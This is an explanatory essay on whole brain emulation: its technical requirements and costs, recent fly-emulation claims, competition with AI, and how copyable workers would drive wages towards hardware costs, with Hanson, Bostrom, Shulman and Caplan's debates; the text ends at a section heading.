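# The Economics of Whole Brain Emulation and What It Would Mean for Global Governance

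## What brain emulation is and why it raises questions of government

A whole brain emulation is software that models a particular human brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would scan a person's brain, build a model from the scan and run it on a computer, where it would remember, reason, talk and work much as the scanned person did. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Older authors call the process "uploading", and "emulation" can also mean the resulting worker.

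Economists and political theorists took an interest in brain emulation because software is easy to copy. Factories make machines quickly, but people take two decades to raise and train, and this slow supply of workers holds back the economy. If a firm could buy computers and load an emulation of a skilled worker onto each one, that limit would disappear. Many assumptions in law and politics would also no longer hold, because they rely on each person existing only once, in one place, and living at one speed.

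A few authors wrote most of the literature on the subject. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked how wages, population and politics would change if emulation arrived before human-level artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution under unchecked competition could eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience. His note *What is a Singleton?* (2005, printed in a journal in 2006) introduced the term "singleton" for a world with one supreme decision-maker, an idea he returned to in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) is a technical plan that grew out of an Oxford workshop. It covers the scanning, modelling and computing that emulation would require, but not the social consequences. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution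 of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) asked whether related copies would form groups whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and how such groups would affect rivalry between states. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) is a book-length treatment of the economic scenario; "em" is Hanson's short word for an emulation.

The social and economic arguments are conditional on emulation becoming cheap. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that his scenario "may not happen", but he thought it worth a book because he put its chance at one percent or more. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk, Hanson (2012) started from competitive markets with little regulation because, he said, economists predict best there. He added that he was not arguing against regulation. His figures for wages and growth therefore describe a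 world in which governments intervene little, so they are a fair account of the pressure governments would be under but a doubtful forecast of what governments would do.

### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the distinction between simulation and emulation from computer science. A simulation matches the outward results of a system. An emulation also reproduces the internal steps that lead to them. They give a strict version in symbols. Let a system have a state x(t) at time t, which changes according to a rule f that depends on the input I and the present state, and which produces an output O through a rule g:

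x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It also emulates the first if F is the same as the first system's rule f once the states of the two systems are matched one to one.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. For an employer, the difference would matter whenever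 a job required something the original worker knew how to do but had never written down.

Even a good emulation would not behave exactly like the original. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and two copies of one person would soon behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation behave in ways the original might have under the same noise.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define levels of success, which start with a list of the brain's parts and rise through a model that shows ordinary brain activity, such as sleep and waking, to one that behaves like a particular individual. An emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job is near the top. The economic arguments require only that level, because wages and treaties depend on what emulations do. They assign separate levels to the questions of whether such an emulation would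 be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

### A scan, models of cells, and computers

One of the three requirements Hanson names is a scan of the brain with fine enough spatial and chemical detail. The thinnest nerve fibres measure about 50 nanometres across or less, and the consensus at the Oxford workshop was that a scanner would have to resolve blocks of roughly 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Present methods destroy the brain, because technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into very thin sections and image each one. The scan would also have to record more than shape, because the strength of a connection depends on molecules that an electron microscope mostly misses.

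The scan yields a static structure. To run it as an emulation, engineers need a working model of each type of cell that predicts what signals the cell sends in response to those it receives, and how those signals lastingly change the cell. Without the lasting changes, an emulation could not learn. How much biological detail these models need is an open question. Most participants in the Oxford workshop expected to need something between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside cells, but two thought that early emulations might have to simulate the states and positions of protein complexes.

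All of them relied on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail the small parts stop mattering individually. Computer chips have this property, so an engineer can predict what a chip will compute without following single electrons. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence in this respect.

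The last requirement is a computer with enough memory to hold the model and enough processing power to run it at a useful speed. The computer must also supply some sort of body and surroundings. Hanson thought that a mind with no connection to the world would probably go mad, but that crude eyes and fingers would be enough for an emulation to write novels or do mathematics. Work on recording, mapping and simulating brains has advanced a good deal since 2008, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but nobody has recorded the individual firings of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain.

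### Running a brain without understanding it

Neuroscientists cannot explain how a brain produces a legal argument or a joke, but Hanson argues that this need not stop people from building a machine that does what a brain does. He compares the problem to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers could watch the program, guess how it works and write a replacement. They could also write an emulator, which makes the new computer respond as the old one did, and then run the old program unchanged. To write the emulator, they need to know how the old computer carries out each basic instruction, but not how the program works.

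In a brain, the cells correspond to the basic instructions and the pattern of connections among them to the program. Engineers who knew how each type of cell processes its signals, and who had copied the pattern from a scan, could run the emulation without knowing why it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom agree, but add that researchers would need some understanding of function to judge which data to collect, and of behaviour to tell whether the emulation worked.

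The comparison shows that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding its higher organisation. They would still need to understand the lower level. This is now the difficult part, because researchers cannot yet reliably infer what a neuron does from how it looks in a scan.

Engineers who port a program without understanding it cannot improve it much. Hanson therefore assumes that early emulations would be closed boxes, so nobody could remove the part that handles music or merge two copies that had diverged. An employer would get a whole person, with that person's memories, habits, loyalties and grievances. Unlike ordinary software, emulations would therefore bargain, form attachments and hold political opinions.

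### One plumber, a thousand copies

Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber. Each morning an operator makes a thousand copies of him, and each copy does one two-hour job using a machine body. When the jobs are over, 999 copies end. The remaining one takes the rest of the day off and repeats the routine the next morning.

The thousand copies do 2,000 hours of plumbing in a day, about what one human plumber does in a year of full-time work. The survivor remembers an easy life of two hours' work followed by 22 hours of leisure. Yet plumbing took up 2,000 of the 2,022 hours that all the copies lived through, or 99 percent. Copying also reduces the total time spent on training. If an apprenticeship takes four years, training a thousand human plumbers takes 4,000 years in total, compared with four years for a thousand copies of one trained plumber.

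The routine is possible because a computer can read out the full state of an emulation and write it into other hardware. The copies share every memory up to that moment and diverge afterwards. All the copies that descend from one scanned person form a lineage, which Hanson calls a clan. The operator can also store the state as a backup or start copies from it later. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own experience. Shulman points out that an employer could save the plumber at his most alert and start every short job from that state, which might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. Hanson estimates a smaller benefit from short-lived copies, a saving of a factor of two or three, and notes the drawback that whatever a copy learned is lost when it ends after the job.

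Deleting a copy frees the computer for the next one. Whether the plumber would agree to deletion depends on his values. Hanson compares it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, and expects lineages that see it that way to do well. An operator who disliked deletion could slow retired copies down instead. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a copy running at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about a thousandth as much to keep.

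An emulation could also run faster than a human brain. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through a year in under nine hours. Running it would cost about a thousand times as much per hour, so each hour of experience would cost about the same as before. A programmer or a lawyer could gain a great deal from this, but a plumber would gain little, because plumbing depends on physical processes that would not speed up.

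Since a saved state is data, the plumber, or a stolen copy of him, could also be sent to another continent over an ordinary communication line. Hanson feared that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of illicit copies might be forced to work in hidden places.

The plumber example shows why emulation would cause problems for existing law. If every adult has a vote, a thousand copies made in one morning have a thousand votes, and anyone with enough hardware can win an election. If one copy commits a crime, a court must decide whether the others share the guilt. Hanson suggested that the law could hold all of them liable and let the lineage insure itself. If a parliament takes a year to pass a law, the fastest emulations would experience the wait as a thousand years. Hanson also argued that copying would lower wages for both emulations and humans, so voters would have strong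 reasons to demand an end to it.

### Coordination, integration and a singleton

A government could settle some of these matters at home, but it could not decide alone whether copying happens at all. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements among many states, a ban in one country would only delay emulation and move it elsewhere.

Economists call such a situation a collective action problem. Each party follows its own interest, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had contributed. Suppose the roof of a building with six flats leaks. Each owner would rather pay a sixth of the repair than live with the leak, but would prefer that the other five pay for it. If all six wait for the others to pay, the roof goes on leaking.

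The owners could coordinate by agreeing on equal shares. Each would keep control of his own money, and the plan would hold as long as everyone paid. Or they could integrate by setting up an association that decides by majority and can collect the money from an owner who voted no. States usually coordinate through a treaty that each government carries out on its own territory. They integrate by placing some decisions under a common institution that can bind them, as European Union members do with import tariffs.

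Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The owners' association is not a singleton because it makes decisions about only one building and a court can overrule it. An international agency with binding power over the copying of emulations would not be a singleton either if a member state could defy it and survive.

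World government is one possible form of singleton. Bostrom also counts a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no one could resist, and a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A singleton need not run everything. It could leave its inhabitants as free to pursue their own ends as citizens of a liberal democracy, and step in only to keep the peace. In his account, all these forms can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and evolutionary competition with terrible outcomes. He also warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", with no neighbours left to overtake it, take in its refugees or serve as a better example.

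Hanson and Shulman differ over how likely the world is to get that far. Hanson told Horgan that global coordination is very hard and that competition will long continue, and he builds his scenario on that assumption. Shulman thinks emulation could make coordination more likely, because a government able to copy one trusted official a billion times could staff an army, a police force and a treaty inspectorate with people whose loyalties it had already tested.

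## What an emulated worker would cost, and whether AI comes first

A laboratory could one day emulate a human brain without changing the economy. If an hour of the emulation's work cost $10,000, no firm would hire it to draft contracts, because human lawyers charge far less. Emulation would affect wages only once an hour of its work cost less than a person's wage for the same work.

Someone must pay once to scan a brain and build working models of its cells. After that, each copy needs computers and electricity for as long as it runs. Making more copies spreads the one-time cost over more hours of work. Suppose that scanning and modelling cost $10 billion. A thousand copies working round the clock for five years would work about 44 million hours, so the one-time cost would add about $230 to each hour. A million copies would reduce that to 23 cents. Much of the modelling could also be reused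 for the next person, because people probably differ more in how their neurons connect than in the rules that each type of neuron follows. The running cost per copy would not fall in this way, because the millionth copy needs as much hardware as the first.

### From fly to mouse to human

The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original 1986 map of a roundworm's nervous system cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, while recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. But a human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost $8.6 trillion even at $100 per neuron.

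Most of the money goes on proofreading. Software traces each neuron through a stack of images, and people then correct its mistakes. In the largest human sample so far, a cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. At that pace, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he found brain emulation absurd in 2023. That year the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million. Laboratories can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets ordinary light microscopes trace the connections,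 and can label neurons with proteins that make each one light up in its own colour. PATHFINDER, a Google program from 2025, does much of the proofreading. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain, so his figure is a projection. At the same price per neuron, a human map would cost about $120 billion.

Researchers are still far from mapping a whole human brain. They have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies, whose brains have about 140,000 neurons. The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and the largest block mapped so far is one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the brain. People have fully proofread only about 2 percent of the neurons in that block. The mapped human sample is 0.00007 percent of a brain.

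A wiring diagram also leaves out most of what a neuron does. To learn that, researchers record neurons in living animals, which brain size limits even more than it limits mapping the wiring. They can record about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain at once, but only about one percent of a mouse's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record a whole human brain neuron by neuron. They propose measuring both wiring and activity in worms, fish and flies to learn how structure predicts function, then applying the result to larger brains. Encouragingly, in mouse cortex the size of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, reliably predicts its strength.

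An emulated worker would also have to learn, so researchers would need to know how synapses change over hours or days as well as how strong they are. That would require watching the same synapses repeatedly, but the methods that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue. A laboratory could instead grow many neurons, stimulate them and preserve each at a different moment. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be needed, but a million might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

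### The flies of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a Silicon Valley start-up, claimed to have given an emulated fly brain a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses connected to a simulated fly in a physics simulator. In the company's video, the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

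Much of this already existed. Philip Shiu and colleagues had published the brain model in *Nature* in 2024, and engineers in Lausanne had built the virtual body. Eon added the link between them, which it had not released when The Decoder covered the work. Libero's *Il cervello di un moscerino "trasferito" su un chip* adds that no peer-reviewed study confirmed that the behaviour came from the brain's wiring alone. The linking software, which turns neural signals into leg movements, could itself supply much of the coordination. Shiu is also a senior scientist at Eon and owns shares in it. He co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which discloses his shares.

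The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault raised a similar problem with later demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). In September, hobbyists connected a new map of a male fly's nervous system to video games. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote. Most of the projects whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the simulated fly that played a rhythm game had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others. He asked how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from what programmers added. That question also applies to Eon, though he was writing about the hobby projects.

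Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, whereas Schons allows five years just to map the mouse's brain. He expects the first human emulation within a few decades rather than a few years, but this is one researcher's judgement, and no one has yet emulated a mouse.

### Twenty thousand chips for one worker

The closest thing to a running emulation of a human brain is a simulation from Fudan University in China. It had 86 billion simplified neurons but only about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The researchers guessed the wiring from a coarse medical scan. The simulation ran on about 14,000 graphics processors and was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

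A more faithful model would need more. The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement for a human brain at about 10 billion billion operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory. The H100, a common chip in AI data centres, holds 80 gigabytes, so the memory alone would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. A model of a mouse brain would fit on 25, which is why a lack of data rather than computers holds back work on mice.

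A more detailed estimate posted online in 2026 arrives at about 20,000 H100s for a human emulation that can learn. Its author discloses that an AI model helped with the calculations, and there is no working emulation to check them against, so they are useful only as a rough guide. The cost then follows directly:

20,000 chips × $2 per chip per hour = $40,000 per hour

An emulation running at human speed would cost $40,000 per hour of work. The same machine could probably run it up to five times faster, because memory determines how many chips the machine needs, and at human speed their processors would be partly idle. At five times human speed, each hour of work would cost $8,000.

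A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times too expensive. Its cost would have to halve five to eight times to match the professional's, and three more times to match that of a worker on $25 an hour.

How long this would take depends mainly on the price of memory, which has improved more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer from 2004 with one from 2024. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold, while memory grew about 540-fold, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. If the price of memory halved at the same pace, the gap to $200 would close in 12 to 17 years. This is only an illustration, because growth in a supercomputer's memory doesn't measure the fall in memory prices. Still, it suggests that if a human scan is decades away, emulations could already be cheap to run by the time one is made.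 How suddenly emulation would spread depends heavily on which requirement is met last, as a later section explains.

The cost also depends on how detailed the model is. A simple program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but most neurons fire only a few times a second, so it is more efficient to update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Engineers might also leave out the weakest synapses to save memory, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work without them.

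| How the model treats synapses | H100 chips | Cost per hour at human speed | Halvings needed to reach $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on signals, leaves out most weak synapses | 10,000 | $20,000 | 6.6 |
| Updates on signals, leaves out a moderate share | 20,000 | $40,000 | 7.6 |
| Updates on signals, keeps all synapses | 40,000 | $80,000 | 8.6 |
| Updates every synapse at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | $0.8–2 million | 12–13.3 |

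This table covers only a small part of the uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biology the model includes, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Modeling each neuron with hundreds of compartments, instead of the five in their more detailed model, would raise the cost further. Even the smallest memory estimate from 2008 would fill the memory of about 7,800 H100s, which would cost nearly $16,000 an hour.

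Hanson made more optimistic assumptions in 1994. He assumed 10¹⁵ bits of memory, which would fit on about 1,600 H100s, and imagined running the model on molecular-scale mechanical computers. With that hardware, an emulation could have lived in a body 7 millimetres tall, moved and thought about 260 times faster than a human, and used 16 watts. Present chips could not run an emulation that fast. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step may take only ten microseconds, but the calculations alone take about eleven. At a hundred times human speed, sending one message across the network would take up the entire microsecond available for each step.

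The rule that cost is proportional to speed also fails for memory. A retired copy running at a thousandth of normal speed fills as much memory as a working copy, so slowing it down would save little. Pausing it and moving its saved state to cheaper storage would save far more.

The supply of chips would also limit the number of early emulations. One forecast puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If these chips did nothing else, they could run 2,000 emulations.

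### The premise that AI is harder

Hanson's 1994 scenario assumes that AI is hard to build. He thought that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face, and that computers would match the brain's power well before programmers could write software to match its abilities. Until such software existed, human intelligence would stay scarce and valuable, so investors could profit by copying it. He recognised that if he were wrong, and people had loyal human-level AIs to work for them, they would hardly need to work except for pleasure, and there would be little demand for an emulation's labour.

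Hanson assumed that an intelligent program would be either written or copied from a brain. Today's AI developers instead train a network on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting its parameters until it performs well. Like emulation, this method doesn't require developers to understand how the finished program works, which Hanson had seen as emulation's great advantage.

In late 2026, AI systems write a large amount of commercial software and carry out some research tasks under human supervision. Experts disagree about whether any of them is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work without being copied from a brain. Emulation is much further from its goal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

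AGI could speed up emulation by designing experiments and tracing neurons, but some of the physical work would still be slow. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature, and preparing brain tissue takes weeks. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would test the whole procedure on mice before trying it on a human. If AGI arrived tomorrow, six months would be a very optimistic estimate for the first human emulation, and a year or more seems more likely.

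The emulation would then compete with the AI that helped to build it. At 2026 prices, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation that spent three hours on the same memo would cost between $24,000 and $120,000. This comparison assumes the two memos are equally good, but the difference is so large that the AI would still be cheaper after a large adjustment for quality. The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could also run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model at once. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells, and much of what the brain does is irrelevant to office work, so engineers can probably design cheaper systems for most jobs.

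Emulations could still have a market if they became much cheaper or if AI progress stopped. Engineers might train a small network to imitate an emulation, which could cut its cost by orders of magnitude. That might work for a few seconds of behaviour, but to copy how a person learns over months, they would probably have to run the expensive original for months as well. AI progress might also stall just short of some human skills, or governments might agree to stop it.

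Of the two objections to Hanson's premise, the one about timing seems stronger to me than the one about cost—

the cost figures could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, whereas nobody disputes that a human scan is many years away. The premise now looks unlikely.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Some people who fear AGI hope that emulation could arrive first and give the world powerful minds with human values. Opponents of that plan replied in 2026 that emulation research would help AI developers long before it produced an emulated person. They call the intermediate results partial emulations, such as a model of a single neuron that stays accurate for days, including in how the neuron learns.

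They argue that because some parts of the brain are easier to reach than others, and some processes last milliseconds while others last weeks, researchers will understand many pieces long before they can assemble a whole brain. Any piece that contributes to human intelligence might also improve an AI system. AI companies have the staff and computers to exploit such a discovery quickly, and an emulation project large enough to succeed could hardly keep its methods secret. On this view, emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds, and it will probably stop short of that.

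The opponents also object to a common shortcut. When researchers cannot measure how some part of the brain works, they can train a network to replace it until the whole model behaves well. A network that produces good behavior is easier to find than one that also works as a human brain does. The result might resemble a person for half a minute, then become less like one as its artificial learning rules took effect. An employer might not mind, but this would be a problem for anyone relying on the emulation to keep the scanned person's character.

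History gives some reason to doubt the argument. The idea of a neural network came from biology, but most later advances in AI, including the design behind today's language models, drew little or nothing from neuroscience. One rough calculation, also made with an AI model's help, suggests that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. The opponents answer that neuroscience has contributed little because it has not yet discovered much, and that a project close to success would have far more to offer. No project has come close, so past experience cannot settle this. The opponents partly exempt research that maps the brain's wiring, because the wiring alone does not reveal how the brain learns.

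If they are right, it becomes harder to deliberately bring about emulation before AI, the order Hanson describes, because money spent on emulation would also help AI development.

### What still applies if the workers are AI

Much of the economic analysis requires only that workers can be copied. Once a firm has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, just as Hanson's operator could run a thousand plumbers. In both cases training happens once, the supply of workers grows as fast as the supply of hardware, and competition pushes the price of work towards the cost of running the workers. The next sections on wages and growth therefore matter even if nobody emulates a brain. The pressure on governments matters too, since a country that banned copyable workers, whether emulations or AI systems, would risk falling behind one that allowed them.

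Other conclusions depend on the workers having human minds. Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who agrees to a new copy of herself only if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. Her preferences set a minimum for the copy's pay, while an AI system without such preferences would cost its owner only the hardware and power. An emulation would also remember being a citizen with a family, property and a vote, and could demand to keep them. AI systems might have moral claims too, but not ones based on a former human life.

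The difference is greatest for loyalty. In Shulman's scenario, a government copies an official whose character it knows from years of service. An AI system has no such past, although its developers can test it, inspect its workings and retrain it, which would be hard to do with an emulation. But retraining may make today's system different from the one they tested last year, so a family of AI models may not share a lasting identity as a lineage of emulations would.

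Even the official's record would be a weaker guarantee of the emulation's behavior than it appears. Drugs, hormones and small genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like the trusted official at first but slowly become a different person. A government would have to watch the first copy for months or years before it could safely make the second.

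## How copying would drive down wages

Suppose hardware has improved until an emulated lawyer costs $1 per hour of work, while human lawyers with her skills earn $50. Hanson argues that copying would then push the pay for legal work down towards $1, even if most people refused to be copied.

In this argument, wages can fall no lower than the emulation subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware, energy and bandwidth an emulation needs to run. Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Bryan Caplan, an economist colleague of Hanson's and a critic of *The Age of Em*, considers Malthus's theory a "colossal failure" for humans, but in a 2016 Econlib post he accepted it for minds that firms can copy like software.

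### The contract lawyer's choice

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not much care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start with only her memories and skills. She might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which depends partly on what it could earn. Suppose she decides that $3 an hour would be enough.

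The copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, so nobody would have to give it anything. While lawyers earn $50 an hour, it could repay quickly. The lawyer might set her minimum a little lower because she would enjoy the company, or a little higher because copies would compete with her for work. Whatever her minimum, her copies would share it because they share her values, and they would go on making copies until pay fell to about $3 an hour.

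Wages would fall even if most lawyers refused to be copied. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing people, just enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages up. If a second emulated lawyer accepts $1.50, her copies will take the work from the first lawyer's copies. The world would then have more lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many former lawyers would be out of work.

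Even if no one in a profession had agreed to a scan, copies from other trades would borrow money and learn the work if it paid well enough. This would take time, because people learn most jobs from their colleagues. Hanson also expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack good bodies. He concedes that a large family of copies might do badly at creative work because they all think alike.

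Human pay might rise at first. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a model in which machines first take over the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise as the machines become more productive. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

### Where copying stops

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a rule for where wages would settle. In symbols, with everything measured per hour of work:

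w = r + T/N + m

Here w is the wage and r is the cost of renting and running the hardware. T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, and N is the total hours its copies will work. The last term, m, is the extra pay needed to get two capable emulations to compete for the job.

Economists call this a free-entry condition. If the wage were higher than the right-hand side, someone could profit by starting another copy. If it were lower, some copies could not pay their bills and would stop running. When training is cheap and several lineages compete, the last two terms are small and the wage is close to r. Hanson estimates that about half of r would go to renting hardware and half to energy and cooling.

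The number of copies depends on the elasticity of demand for labor, which measures how much more work employers buy as wages fall. If the elasticity is a constant ε, the hours that employers buy are proportional to w^(−ε), where w is the hourly wage. A fall in the wage from $50 to $1 then multiplies the hours by 50^ε and the total wage bill by 50^(ε−1).

| Elasticity | Hours of work bought | Total wage bill | Gain to the buyers of work |
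|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times as many | 14 percent of the old one | 1.7 times the old wage bill |
| 1 | 50 times as many | unchanged | 3.9 times the old wage bill |
| 2 | 2,500 times as many | 50 times the old one | 49 times the old wage bill |

Buyers gain because they pay less for the hours they were already buying and most of the additional hours are worth more to them than $1. Nobody has measured demand over a fifty-fold fall in wages, so the table only illustrates how much the results depend on the elasticity.

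The table also assumes that the price of hardware doesn't rise with demand. Hardware would be scarce at first, and copies would bid against one another for machines until rent took most of the $50. Human lawyers' pay would then fall only as fast as factories could build more hardware, but the copies would be poor from the first day, and the owners of the chips would collect the difference. Hanson expects wages to fall quickly because, as he wrote in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), the number of emulations can grow as fast as factories make computers to run them.

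If a copy cost $1 an hour to run, even while resting, and worked eight hours a day, the wage floor would rise to $3 per hour worked. An employer who wanted to pay close to $1 would therefore use short-lived copies like the plumber's.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on one of Caplan's posts on Econlib, asked why anyone would want so many copies. In Malthus's theory, sexual desire leads people to have children whether or not they can afford them, but no such drive leads to copying. One answer, from Hanson's lawyer example, is that the copy or its lender gains from one more copy as long as the wage exceeds the running cost. Woolsey had also asked what all these emulations would produce. In the comments on an earlier Econlib post, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means things like computers, energy and cooling. Woolsey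 found it irrational to devote an economy's resources to housing more workers, but this can happen without anyone wanting it, as long as each copy earns enough to cover its own costs.

### Why a few lineages would get most of the work

Training makes the labour market resemble the software market. Suppose it costs $1 million to train an emulation as an expert on some branch of tax law, and each copy works 10,000 hours before its knowledge goes out of date. Training then adds $1 to the cost of each hour of work if there are 100 copies, and one cent if there are 10,000.

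A software company charges more for a program than it costs to make another copy, because it must recover the cost of writing the program. A lineage would have to do the same. If two lineages each paid for the training and then cut their prices to $1, neither would get its million back. A second lineage will therefore enter the market only if it expects to charge somewhat more than the running cost.

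Copying would also take work away from second-best workers. Firms hire ordinary lawyers because the best ones are busy or expensive. If a firm can hire unlimited copies of the best lawyer at $1 an hour, an emulated rival who takes 10 percent longer over every contract must accept about 91 cents an hour, which is less than it costs to run her.

In 1994 Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job. In his book, the 1,000 most productive lineages earn most of the wages. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias replying to Caplan, Hanson took the few hundred most productive people alive today as the best guide to what emulated workers would be like. No theory gives an exact number, which would depend on how many distinct skills employers need and how easily the best people in one trade could learn another.

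Pay would differ much less between emulations than it does between people. Exceptional ability earns more today because it is rare, but the most able emulation could be copied as often as any other. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson concludes that wages would vary to cover the cost of training but for little other reason. If employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors in an emulation economy.

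### Who gets richer

Total wealth can rise while pay per worker falls. For example, an economy's output might be the square root of K × L, where K is capital such as land, buildings and machines, and L is hours of work. Workers and owners of capital would each receive half of the output, and the elasticity of demand for labour would be 2. If L grew 2,500-fold while K stayed the same, output would grow 50-fold. The wage would fall to a fiftieth of what it was, and owners of capital would receive 50 times as much.

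Before copying, two humans in this economy might each earn $100,000 a year by working 2,000 hours at $50 an hour. One also receives $10,000 a year from shares, and the other owns nothing. Once copying has cut the wage to $1 an hour, each could earn $2,000 a year for the same hours, and the first would also receive $500,000 a year from the shares. The second would have to live on $2,000, which might pay for an emulation's computer but not for a human's food and rent. A rise in total wages would not help, because the emulations would spend their wages on hardware and power.

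Hanson argues that nearly everyone could still gain. If most people held a similar mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, their investment income would more than replace their wages. People could prepare by trading part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. But he acknowledges that many would not, and that tax laws encourage them to keep their savings in a house. In reply to a later critic, he blamed the resulting inequality among humans on a failure to insure. This is hard on anyone who had no savings to begin with, and he told io9 that such people might or might not receive charity.

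Failing that, he would tax copies and compensate the losers. With an elasticity of 1, a tax of $1 an hour would raise the price of an hour's work to $2. Employers would still buy 25 times as much work as before emulation, and the tax would raise half the old wage bill, provided employers could not move the copies abroad. Hanson notes that, per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

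Caplan thinks Hanson understates how well human owners would do. In his review, he objects that Hanson calls humans "marginalized" when they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. He adds in a later post that nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars.

Caplan also doubts that humans could keep their property. Fast emulations might live through a hundred generations in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over the year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent. Hanson had compared humans to today's pensioners, whom workers rarely rob, partly because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everyone's property. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Caplan chose the 0.5 percent for illustration, and his calculation treats the generations as independent,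 although they would share laws and memories. But human owners would depend on institutions that lasted through thousands of years of the emulations' experience, and few human institutions have lasted that long.

### Would workers consent, and would anyone ask them?

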